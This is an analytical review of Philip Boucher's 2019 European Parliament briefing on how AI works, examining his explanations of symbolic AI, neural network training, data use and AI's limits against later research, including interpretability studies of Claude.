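# "How artificial intelligence works": Philip Boucher's 2019 briefing for the European Parliament

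## The briefing, its author and its intended readers

Philip Boucher's *How artificial intelligence works* is a ten-page introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for the members and staff of the European Parliament, the elected legislature of the European Union. The Parliament's research service published it in March 2019 as document PE 634.420. Boucher describes in plain language how computers follow rules written by experts, how neural networks learn from data, and what further kinds of AI people were speculating about at the time. His companion briefing from the same month covers AI's benefits and risks.

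The mission of the European Parliamentary Research Service, according to *About EPRS*, is to provide "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" of EU policy to members, their staff and committees. Its briefings run to twelve pages at most, according to Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, and Boucher's uses most of that length. He worked in the service's Scientific Foresight Unit, which supports the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The panel is still known as STOA, from its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. It had 25 members, all politicians, when Kuljanic and Millar (2019) described its new line-up in October 2019. It offers the Parliament's committees studies, workshops and a scheme that pairs members with scientists. EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists the briefing as a STOA project. Its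 project record, *How artificial intelligence works*, dates the work from October 2018 to March 2019.

According to the disclaimer on its last page, the briefing is background material for parliamentary work, its author is solely responsible for the content, and no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament. Boucher was an official who had studied the subject. The OECD's profile *Philip Boucher*, which he supplied for a meeting of parliamentarians, lists a degree in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in innovation management and policy. He mentions the degree only once in the briefing, when he recalls that as recently as 2005, while he was training as an AI programmer, his courses still treated image and speech recognition as problems of encoding human expertise. The methods he explains in the briefing displaced that approach soon afterwards.

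### One word for too many things

Boucher begins by saying that since the field's earliest days, people have defined AI by whether its results look intelligent, whatever method produces them. The term therefore covers both a tool that helps doctors identify cancer and self-replicating robots that might enslave humanity centuries from now. Because AI in this sense ranges from low-risk to high-risk, he finds it unsurprising that people disagree about it. Two legislators who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether to restrict AI because one is thinking of tumour scans and the other of the robots.

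Boucher chose to explain the methods of AI rather than define the term more tightly, so that a reader who hears a claim about AI can ask which technique it concerns and whether that technique exists yet. (He adopted the European Commission's definition a year later, in his longer study *Artificial intelligence* (2020).) He promises to explain what is "deep" about deep learning and to show that AI is "more maths than magic". In his concluding remarks, he says that debates about the singularity, the point at which AI could produce still more capable AI, are worth having but do little to help with the more urgent job of responding to the AI already in use. That may be sound advice, but it does not follow from his explanation of the methods, because knowing how a network computes its output does not settle how much time a parliament should give to what may come later.

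Boucher's ten pages explain how AI works and do not name any EU law. The Parliament already had an introduction to AI that approached it through law and social effects, *Understanding artificial intelligence*, written fourteen months earlier by another EPRS analyst, Vincent Reillon (2018). In his summary, Reillon explains the mechanism in one sentence, saying that the algorithms find statistical correlations in data. He then discusses privacy, bias, jobs and how much autonomy to give systems whose decisions could change lives. He also points members to the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and to the Parliament's own request, in February 2017, for updated rules on robotics and AI.

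Reillon and Boucher agreed on a good deal, including that current systems do not understand what they do and that superintelligence was remote. They disagreed about what a legislator most needs to know. Boucher spent more pages on how AI works, which made him somewhat more precise. Reillon wrote that there is "no way to know" how AI systems reach their conclusions. Boucher wrote that an engineer can account for any move a game-playing network makes, since its structure determines the move mathematically, but has far more trouble explaining why a network with that structure plays well. Accounting for a single move and explaining the network's success are different problems for anyone drafting a rule that requires companies to explain automated decisions.

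### Writing for people who do not program

The briefing promises maths but uses remarkably little notation. The only examples are an expression for the number of states a quantum computer can hold and the word sum "king - man + woman = queen". Boucher describes an artificial neuron, for instance, as something that might add up its inputs and output 1 if the total is over 50, and 0 if it is not. A reader can follow this without algebra, and it shows that nothing mysterious happens inside the neuron.

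Boucher's main teaching example is a program that plays backgammon. He first uses it to show what goes into a neural network (the dice roll and the positions of the pieces, as numbers) and what comes out (a move). He then uses it to explain how a population of random, very weak players can improve if the losers are deleted and the winners are combined and mutated. The example is perhaps most useful when he describes the engineer's work, such as deciding how to turn a board into numbers and what should happen when the network proposes an illegal move. His point is that the learning algorithm does much less on its own than people suppose.

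Backgammon also has limits as an example. It has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and no personal data, while the cases that trouble legislators usually involve plenty of personal data and have neither fixed rules nor a clear winner. When Boucher discusses whose data an engineer may lawfully use, he switches to examples involving social media posts and pictures of cats.

He also leaves the game aside to explain gradient descent, which trains a network through small changes that each reduce its error. He borrows the familiar comparison of a hiker who can see only one metre in each direction and tries to get down a mountain by always taking the steepest step downwards. The hiker can end up in a hole near the top, where every step leads up, so the comparison also shows how training can fail. Two pages later, Boucher uses the hiker again to explain the learning rate, a setting that the engineer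 chooses. A faster rate is like a hiker who "thinks less and walks more".

Boucher takes other examples from his readers' everyday life and work. Tax calculation illustrates rule-based software, and predictive text on a phone illustrates simple language production. He also explains that early data-driven translation tools looked up phrases in texts that experts had translated, notably those of the European Parliament, which works in two dozen languages. Newer tools, he writes, use neural networks trained on the same material.

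His sourcing suits the same audience. The briefing has no footnotes or bibliography, only some thirty-five links in the running text. About ten lead to scholarly work, and oddly, most of these concern optimisation methods modelled on ants, bees and hunting packs, or networks that generate fake images. For deep learning and for backpropagation, the calculation at the centre of modern training, the links go to online tutorials and personal blogs. A link on the human habit of seeing faces in clouds leads to a contact-lens retailer. The choice is defensible, because a parliamentary assistant with an hour to spare will get more from a good tutorial than from a journal article. But readers have little means of checking the central claims or seeing where some of the ideas came from.

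### Where the three waves came from

Boucher arranges the subject in waves, a grouping he says gives a sense of the chronology. The first is symbolic AI, in which experts write the rules. The second is machine learning, in which programs improve by training, usually on data. The "future waves" that come after these are all speculative.

The scheme closely resembles one from the US military's research agency, DARPA. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, set out the agency's version in a talk that Technica Curiosa published as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He describes a first wave of "handcrafted knowledge", a second of statistical learning, and a third of "contextual adaptation", in which systems would build models of the world and use them to explain their decisions. In *John Launchbury*, a page published by Galois, the software company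 he founded, he dates the idea to 2015 and says one aim was to put his office's research portfolio into context.

Shared examples alone are weak evidence that Boucher borrowed from Launchbury. Both illustrate the first wave with tax software, but that example was in general circulation, and Highnam (2019) used it in DARPA's testimony to US senators the same month the briefing came out. The handwriting example is stronger evidence. Launchbury describes a system that has a model of how the hand moves on the page, so it needs only one or two samples of a character, where ordinary machine learning needs 50,000 or more. Boucher's passage on contextual AI describes a handwriting system that draws on knowledge of "how people use hands and pens" and so needs less training data.

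Boucher opens that passage with "It has been suggested" and does not say who suggested it. He does link to a YouTube video, set to start about seven minutes in, and he gives the same link in a footnote to his 2020 study, where he identifies it as DARPA work from 2017. So the idea of contextual AI came to the briefing from DARPA. The wave scheme as a whole very likely did too, though Boucher does not say so.

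The origin matters because DARPA had a programme to promote. In September 2018, a month before Boucher's project began, the agency announced more than $2 billion for third-wave research (DARPA, 2018). Boucher knew about the funding, since he mentions it in the companion briefing as a strategy to embed AI in weapons systems. Readers of *How artificial intelligence works* alone would not learn that DARPA had anything to do with its ideas.

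*Third Wave AI?*, a 2018 post on the philosophy-of-mind blog Conscious Entities, had already called the three waves "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because they leave out the dead ends and periods of disillusion in AI's history and make the third wave look inevitable. The objection about inevitability mostly does not apply to Boucher. He turned Launchbury's single third wave into six possible directions, including quantum computing and whole-brain emulation, stressed the technical barriers, and warned against treating superintelligence as nearly certain.

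The complaint about history still applies to Boucher. The briefing doesn't mention the "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed, and it orders the waves by when their methods came into wide use. The ideas behind machine learning are as old as those behind symbolic AI, as Boucher noted in 2020. Dividing AI into waves also makes it easy to assume that any large gain in ability has to wait for a new wave, and Boucher relied heavily on this assumption in his later comments on the limits of AI.

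### The companion briefing and the purpose of explaining

Boucher's eight-page *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019) treats policy as a balance between using AI too little and using it too much. Underuse can be accidental. For example, Europe's fragmented markets leave developers of health-screening tools with fewer medical records than their competitors in the United States or China have. Underuse can also be deliberate, as when a country restricts the transfer of those records. Boucher accepts that such restrictions slow development, but he thinks they may be justified on ethical grounds and that greater public trust may later make up for the delay. As for overuse, he worries that people will give AI work it cannot do because it speaks or moves as though it understood them, and that people who rely on systems that work well will lose practice. He gives the example of flight AF447,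 on which all 228 people died in 2009 after the automated controls malfunctioned and the pilots could not take over smoothly.

In the same briefing he rejects what scholars of technology call the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it or appreciate its benefits. He calls the model inaccurate, because opposition usually reflects a lack of control over outcomes, and ineffective, because people who hear only good news about a technology tend to hold their position more firmly. He did not think AI faced much public opposition in 2019. This might mean that people accepted the trade-off as they saw it, or that they felt powerless, since nobody can stand in front of an algorithm as protesters can in front of a nuclear power station.

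If opposition to AI does not come from ignorance, a ten-page explanation of how it works needs a purpose other than winning support. Boucher gives one in his discussion of overuse, where he writes that knowing how AI works "can have a demystifying effect" and that readers who see the mathematical tricks also see their limits. He expects this knowledge to make readers trust AI less, whereas the deficit model predicts that it would make them like AI more. The case for explaining AI is also stronger for legislators, his intended readers, than for the public. They have some of the control over outcomes that he thinks the public lacks, and they cannot use it well if they cannot tell one method from another.

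This is still a kind of deficit model, except that it expects explanation to reduce people's confidence in the technology rather than raise it. Boucher offers no evidence that explanation reduces overconfidence, and his own air-crash example suggests that it would help with only part of the problem. The crew of AF447 were trained professionals who, on his account, lacked the ability to take over at short notice, and a lesson on how the autopilot worked would not have given them that ability. The approach also depends heavily on the explainer being right about the limits of AI. A member of the Parliament who learned from Boucher what AI could not do would rely on his mistakes as well as his insights when voting. Such mistakes would tend to lead to the underuse he also wanted to prevent, or to too little preparation for systems that turn out to be more capable than he expected.

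## Rules written by experts and networks trained on data

Experts supply everything in a symbolic AI system, the first of Boucher's waves. Its rules often take the form "if this, then that, else something else", and the computer follows them step by step. To use his tax example, suppose a country taxes income above €10,000 at 20%. The rule is that if income is €10,000 or less, then the tax is zero, else it is 20% of the amount above €10,000. Someone who earns €30,000 owes €4,000. If the program calculates €5,000 instead, an official can go through the rules, find the faulty one and correct it.

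This is why Boucher thinks people can easily understand such systems. He is right about single decisions, but a whole system can have too many rules to inspect easily, even if each is in plain language. Boucher also thinks a messy problem would need so many rules and exceptions that the program would soon become very large and complicated. He estimates that capturing how a doctor reaches a decision would take millions of rules, which might still miss the doctor's intuition.

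Fuzzy logic makes rules less rigid by letting a statement have a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given patient, "has a fever" might be true to degree 0.7 and "has a bad cough" to degree 0.4. Designers commonly take the lower value for "and", so a rule that begins "if fever and cough" applies with strength 0.4. Boucher mentions its use in stock-trading programs and in cameras that adjust their own settings. He describes the truth value as the extent to which patients "might have" an illness, which blurs the difference between degree and probability. A value of 0.7 for "has a fever" means that the patient's temperature is fairly high, not that the patient has a 70% chance of a fever.

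Boucher thinks symbolic AI copes worst when the rules change in real time. But systems trained on data generally don't adapt to new rules by themselves either. A network trained on last year's tax returns would keep applying last year's rates until somebody retrained it, whereas a rule-based tax program needs only one edited line. Symbolic AI's greater handicap is that nobody knows how to write down some rules, such as how to tell that a photograph shows a cat.

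### From a board to a move

An engineer might represent a backgammon board with one number for each of its 24 points, positive for the player's own pieces and negative for the opponent's, plus a few more for the dice and for pieces off the board. These numbers enter the network's input layer. Each neuron in the next layer, a hidden layer, receives several of them and passes on a single number. The engineer interprets the numbers from the last layer as a move.

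One of Boucher's sample neurons outputs 1 only if its inputs total more than 50. With inputs of 20, 15 and 25, the total is 60, so the output is 1. If the last input drops to 15, the total is exactly 50 and the output is 0. His other sample neuron multiplies each input by a weight before adding them. With weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.2, the original inputs total 10 + 30 + 5 = 45.

Neurons in working networks usually add up weighted inputs and then pass the total through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. Without this function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such a model fails on any interesting problem that is not linear. Boucher presents the two steps as two separate neurons, a simplification that causes trouble for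 a legislator only when he explains training.

### Training a single weight

Training changes the weights so that the outputs come closer to the right answers. For example, a network might have one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the weight starts at 3, the network outputs 6. If the correct output is 10, the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight as 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error.

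Gradient descent multiplies the slope by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. At a rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, the output is 9.2 and the error falls to 0.64. At a rate of 0.3, the weight becomes 7.8, well past the ideal value of 5, and the error rises to 31.36. Another step at that rate raises the error above 61.

Boucher makes two small errors about the learning rate, neither of which would mislead a legislator. He presents it as a balance between speed and accuracy, but here any rate above 0.25 makes the result worse at every step. He also uses the term for the number of evaluations the engineer allows before choosing a direction. That is a separate setting, closest to the batch size, which is the number of training examples whose errors the program averages before each step.

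Boucher's account of how the program finds the slope is a more serious problem. He first explains, correctly, that calculus generates an error signal, which passes backwards through the network. In the next paragraph, however, he describes a different procedure, trial and error, in which "a few different kinds of small changes are tested and evaluated" and the best one is chosen.

Backpropagation calculates each weight's slope without trials. If a second weight, equal to 1, follows the first, the output is still 6. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. Multiplying −8 by the 6 that enters the second weight gives that weight's slope, −48. Multiplying −8 by the second weight, 1, and by the original input, 2, gives the first weight's slope, −16. The calculation starts at the output so that the program can work out −8 once and use it for both weights. Boucher wrongly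 says it starts there because the output layer has a stronger impact on the result.

According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, one forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the weights, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Testing each weight separately takes one run per weight plus one more, so a network with a million weights would need 1,000,001 runs for a single step. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, had described the same advantage four years before the briefing. The briefing's simplification is misleading because someone who pictures training as trying out a few changes cannot see how it could work with billions of weights, and so would probably underestimate how far the method could go.

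The sample neuron with the threshold cannot learn by this method. With its total at 60, cutting the weight on the input of 25 from 1 to 0.9 brings the total to 57.5, and the output is still 1. The output stays at 1 until the weight reaches 0.6, when it drops to 0. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting the weight. Engineers who need threshold neurons can substitute a smooth function during the backward pass, as *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) explains. More often they choose a different neuron, for example one that outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 50. For the same inputs it would output 10, and every small change in a weight would alter that number. Since the threshold neuron has no usable slope and Boucher's other sample neuron is linear, a deep network built from them could not learn in the way he describes. This would confuse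 a student who tried to program one, but it makes no difference to anyone drafting a law.

### Training by competition

The threshold neuron would work under the evolutionary method, which requires only the results of the networks' games. Boucher is struck that this method succeeds without strategic hints or data, and "without even being told the rules". That is true of the networks, but somebody has to program the rules into the simulated game that determines the winner. Engineers can therefore evolve a backgammon player far more easily than a system for judging asylum claims, because no one has a simulator that reveals the right answer to a claim.

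Gradient descent is better suited than evolution to training large networks, but Boucher gives them roughly equal space, so a reader could reasonably take them for equals. The backward pass in gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight, whereas a game gives only one result for the whole network. Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, the best-known backgammon network, at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, using backpropagation to adjust its weights as its estimate of the winner changed. Although the briefing's main example is a backgammon player, it never mentions this method, which is called reinforcement learning and involves a program learning from rewards such as a win.

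Evolutionary methods have since proved useful elsewhere. Halverson points to FunSearch, which found new constructions in combinatorics, and to AlphaEvolve, which improved a procedure for multiplying matrices. Both evolve computer programs rather than the weights of a network. Boucher had already listed optimising programs among the uses of evolutionary methods.

### Data, tests and the engineer's choices

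The briefing's warnings about data have held up even better. "Data in the wild" is material produced for one purpose that others can obtain and use for another. Boucher cautions that using it may be unreliable, unethical or illegal. Some of it is under copyright, some requires its owner's consent, and an engineer who accidentally stores terrorist propaganda may still be breaking the law. His example is a research project that studies people's reactions to the news through their blogs and social media posts. Such data has since become the main training material for AI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques use a predictor trained on "a very large corpus of data".

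Engineers must also hold some data back for testing. With 10,000 pictures of cats and other animals, they might train on 8,000 and test on 2,000. A network that gets 99% of the training pictures right but only 60% of the test pictures has mostly memorised the training pictures. Boucher explains this clearly, but he leaves out that a test becomes less reliable when engineers use it to choose between designs. If an engineer tries fifty designs and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Careful engineers choose between designs using a third set of data and save the test set for the end. A legislator who wants companies to prove that their systems are accurate needs to know this far more than how a sample neuron works.

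The engineer also chooses the number of layers, the size of an evolving population and how strongly to mutate it, among many other things. Boucher calls this a craft with no objectively correct formula, and insists that the algorithm only follows the engineer's precise instructions. Those instructions specify how the network learns but not its moves, which the engineer may be unable to predict. Boucher's list of choices is still useful for a legislator, because a regulator could require a company to record and justify them.

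### Size, memory and holes in the mountain

Boucher passes on a suggestion that three hidden layers are enough "to solve any kind of problem", although he adds that many networks have dozens. The established result, the universal approximation theorem, needs only one. As Halverson states it, such a network can match any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. Pairs of neurons can produce small bumps, and enough bumps of the right height will trace any curve. But the theorem does not give the number of neurons required or a way to find the weights. According to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), it also does not guarantee that a network trained on limited data will do well on new cases. The same work explains that engineers use many layers anyway because the number of separate straight pieces from which a network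 can build its function grows exponentially with depth.

The number of layers should be one rather than three, but this hardly matters. The phrase "any kind of problem" is more dangerous, because the theorem assumes that the inputs determine the answer. If the facts in a prisoner's file do not determine whether he will reoffend, a network cannot work out the answer from them, however many layers it has.

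Boucher also warns that networks with too many neurons tend to memorise their training data "instead of learning general rules", as textbooks also taught. Yet researchers have found that as a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern they call double descent. The second fall begins around the size at which the network can fit all its training data perfectly. Wilson (2025) offers an explanation in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Beyond that size, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The simpler ones, which also work on new data, make up a growing share of these settings, so training is more likely to find one. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, and that stopping training early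 can remove it. Whether or not the pattern appears, a large number of neurons is no longer a reason to expect poor results.

The words "instead of" also imply that a network either memorises or generalises, when it can do both. Wilson describes networks that fit even wrongly labelled training examples perfectly and still perform fairly well on new ones. A legislator relying on the briefing might base a privacy or copyright rule on the mistaken assumption that a system which performs well has not stored anybody's personal data or copyrighted text.

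The hiker who gets stuck in a hole near the top of the mountain also reflects an older view. According to *Model Merging* (2026), researchers long believed that large networks were hard to train because the error landscape was full of poor local minima, until experiments began to cast doubt on this. A hiker can move in only two dimensions, but a network can change millions of weights, and a point is a local minimum only if the error rises in every one of those directions. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) review arguments that poor local minima become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions increases, but they caution that these arguments rest on assumptions nobody has verified for practical networks. The evidence is firmer that separate good solutions are often connected by paths along which the error stays low.

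Boucher's remedy is to repeat the training many times from different starting points. This is sensible for a small network that plays backgammon but too expensive for the largest models, whose developers manage without it. The hiker analogy still explains gradient descent well, but it makes the method look more fragile than it has turned out to be.

### The methods he left out

Boucher comes closest to discussing the transformer, the most important recent technique, when he mentions translation tools that use neural networks. Researchers at Google had published this network design, which they first built for translation, in 2017. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it calculates how much to draw on each of the others, an operation known as attention. In Halverson's example, "bank" starts with the same set of numbers in every sentence, and attention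 then adjusts them according to whether "river" or "deposit" is nearby.

Boucher defines a network's error as the gap between its output and the right answer in the labelled data, which suggests that people must label the data first. Large language models are transformers trained to predict the next token. This training needs no human labels, because the correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model of this kind, the month before the briefing appeared, so it is understandable that Boucher did not foresee where the technique would lead.

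The briefing's omission of reinforcement learning is harder to excuse. DeepMind had used it to train AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 in front of a worldwide audience. It is now the second stage of training for language models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches them to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. A reader who knew only the briefing's methods would not know that companies now train AI on rewards as well as examples, or that somebody has to decide what to reward.

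### Whether progress came from data

Boucher attributes the major recent advances in machine learning to "massive increases in the availability of data" rather than to major breakthroughs in technique. For image recognition up to 2019 this is partly right, since backpropagation was decades old and the millions of labelled photographs were new. But he leaves out computing power, which had grown at least as much.

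Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite estimates that the computing power used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold in a decade, and that better algorithms made each unit of computing about 22,000 times more productive between 2012 and 2023. Their own reconstruction accounts for a gain of 3,360 times. The switch from an older kind of network to the transformer provides 72% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this from small experiments, so the exact share is uncertain. They also found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, which helps to explain why an observer in 2019 could miss it.

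*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives Boucher better support. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. However, their comparison begins two years after the transformer's publication and holds computing power fixed, so it excludes the two strongest rival explanations. The data had also improved in quality as well as quantity, partly because researchers had invented better filtering methods, which are themselves techniques.

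More recent gains fit his claim less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

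The idea that data alone drives progress could mislead a legislator more than any other simplification in the briefing's account of machine learning. A parliament that accepted it and wanted to speed AI up or slow it down would concentrate on who may use which records. It would pay too little attention to chips and data centres, and a new training method could surprise it even if the supply of data had barely changed.

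## What the briefing said AI could not do

Boucher thinks that neural networks do not "really understand the world". He also argues that computers lack imagination and that even engineers have great trouble explaining why a trained network plays a game well. He concludes from these limits that the AI of 2019 was far from general intelligence.

### Words as lists of numbers

Boucher's evidence about understanding comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. A program calculates the numbers from a large amount of text. To see how "king - man + woman = queen" works, suppose each word has just two numbers, the first for how royal it is and the second for how male. King is (0.9, 0.9), man is (0.1, 0.9), woman is (0.1, 0.1) and queen is (0.9, 0.1). Subtracting man from king leaves (0.8, 0), and adding woman gives (0.9, 0.1), which is queen.

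Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one measures. The sum rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so the program picks the nearest word. It usually has to exclude the three words in the question, because otherwise the nearest is often "king" again. In most systems, two words are close if they occur in similar contexts, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close even if few sentences contain both. Boucher describes closeness more loosely, as how often two words occur near each other.

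Boucher's argument holds despite these details. He argues that a word vector records only statistics about which words people use together, and that the meaning of a word cannot be reduced to such statistics. A program may therefore place "barked" closer to "dog" than to "cat" without knowing what barking is. He adds that it might be dangerous to think AI understands when it is "just very good at behaving as though it does".

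Boucher asserts the second premise without defending it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate desert islands, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, it cannot give useful advice because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

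Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disagree in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for words such as "inflation" and "Thursday", which nobody learns by looking at an example. On their view, a system that captures those relations has an important part of the meaning.

Even if word vectors contain no meaning, a system that uses them might still understand something, just as a person knows what barking is although no single brain cell does. A program that predicts text may also do better if it represents what the text describes. If a woman in a story moves her key from a drawer to her coat and later needs it, a program that keeps track of the key will predict the next words better than one that only counts which words occur together.

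### Looking for the steps

Researchers have since found such intermediate representations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". To find out whether it had memorised the sentence, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

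They then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, though the researchers also found a shortcut working alongside it.

For language models, Boucher's first premise is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. A model that can find the state and then its capital does more than record which words go together. The experiment does not settle his second premise. Everything Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned about Texas came from its training data, and Bender and Koller could reply that it had only found a richer pattern in the words. The model has some understanding if that means combining facts to answer a question, but tracing features cannot show whether it has the kind that requires contact with the things words refer to, or a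 conscious grasp of them.

Boucher's practical warning does not depend on that question. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines to answer by default, but features for a familiar name switch this default off. The researchers activated those features artificially and got the model to state, quite consistently, that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen naturally when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In either case, a user sees a fluent answer and cannot tell that the model lacks the knowledge to support it.

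### Collins and the need for a society

The best reply to the tracing experiments comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, author of *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), whom Boucher cites only once. In Boucher's summary, a being probably has to live among people to become intelligent, and needs a human body to do so. Boucher therefore doubts that a simulated population of networks would develop anything like human intelligence, but the point applies to language models too. Someone who understands "barked" may have lain awake because of a neighbour's dog, wondered whether to complain, and heard what other people thought about it. A language model has only been trained on many written accounts of such nights.

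The claim about the body is weaker than the claim about society, as Collins's own career shows. Collins, a sociologist, spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their work, and then answered technical questions about it in writing. Most of the physicists who compared his answers with a real specialist's could not tell which were which. If he could learn that much from conversation, a language model might learn some of it from the written conversation of millions of people. Collins already shared an ordinary human life with the physicists, but language models have learned far more from text alone than Boucher's summary would suggest.

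### Imagination and procedure

Boucher's argument about creativity starts from the premises that computers only follow precise instructions and that following instructions involves no imagination. So when somebody explains how a program produced a surprising picture or sentence, the appearance of creativity "fades". His first example is that a computer cannot even think of a random number and has to calculate one that looks random, for instance by taking the fifth decimal place of the time between two mouse clicks.

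Generating random numbers is a poor test of imagination. People who make up a series of coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often. But many processors can now generate random numbers from electrical noise, and people don't consider them imaginative for doing so.

The dumbbell example is better. Google's engineers took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and repeatedly adjusted an image to strengthen whatever the network associated with dumbbells. The resulting dumbbells had arms attached, probably because the training photographs showed too few dumbbells on their own. The network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it. But this failure came from the training photographs, not from the network following a procedure, and more varied photographs might have fixed it.

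A more basic objection is that brains are mechanisms too. If neuroscientists could describe every step a composer's brain took to produce a song, the song would be no less original. Boucher comes close to accepting this when he imagines a complete digital copy of a human brain and asks whether it would be conscious and whether deleting it would be murder. The copy would also be a computer carrying out a procedure, and if that were enough to rule out a mind, he would have had no reason to leave these questions open.

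In at least one case, exposing the mechanism made a model look more creative. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the line began, and the model wrote a line that led to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Anthropic reports, the line ended with "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed the plan.

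Mathematics is a harder test of originality, although people have to check that a result is new. Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

That doubt does not apply to the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line in place, so points on the line may move along it but not off it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, and every bounded linear transformation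 keeps some closed subspace in place other than the zero point and the whole space.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample found by one of its internal Claude models, a transformation that keeps no such part in place. Three separate proof-checking programs accepted it in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Mathematicians had built counterexamples for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s, so the model had earlier work to draw on, as a human mathematician would, but it could not have copied the answer. Two papers from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite. Whether or not this counts as imagination, following a procedure did not prevent the model from finding something experts had missed.

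### Explaining why a move is good

Boucher makes a stronger point when he distinguishes showing how a network calculated a move from explaining why the move is good. Nobody chose the weights with a strategy in mind, so listing them does not describe the strategy, and even the engineers find the logic "very difficult to explain". He writes this about networks trained by evolution, but it applies equally to those trained by gradient descent.

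The difficulty may lie in the tools rather than in the networks. The dumbbell pictures already showed developers something about what a network had learned, and the Dallas experiment went much further. But "very difficult" was still a fair description in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are its successes. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic, a person needed several hours to make sense of the result, which captured only a fraction of the computation.

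Asking the model is easier but less reliable. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. Some of its reports may be more accurate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of internal patterns that Claude can describe when someone asks what it is thinking about, and finds that Claude is less able to report on the rest of its processing. If a law accepted a model's own account as an explanation of its decision, some of the explanations would therefore be accurate and others invented.

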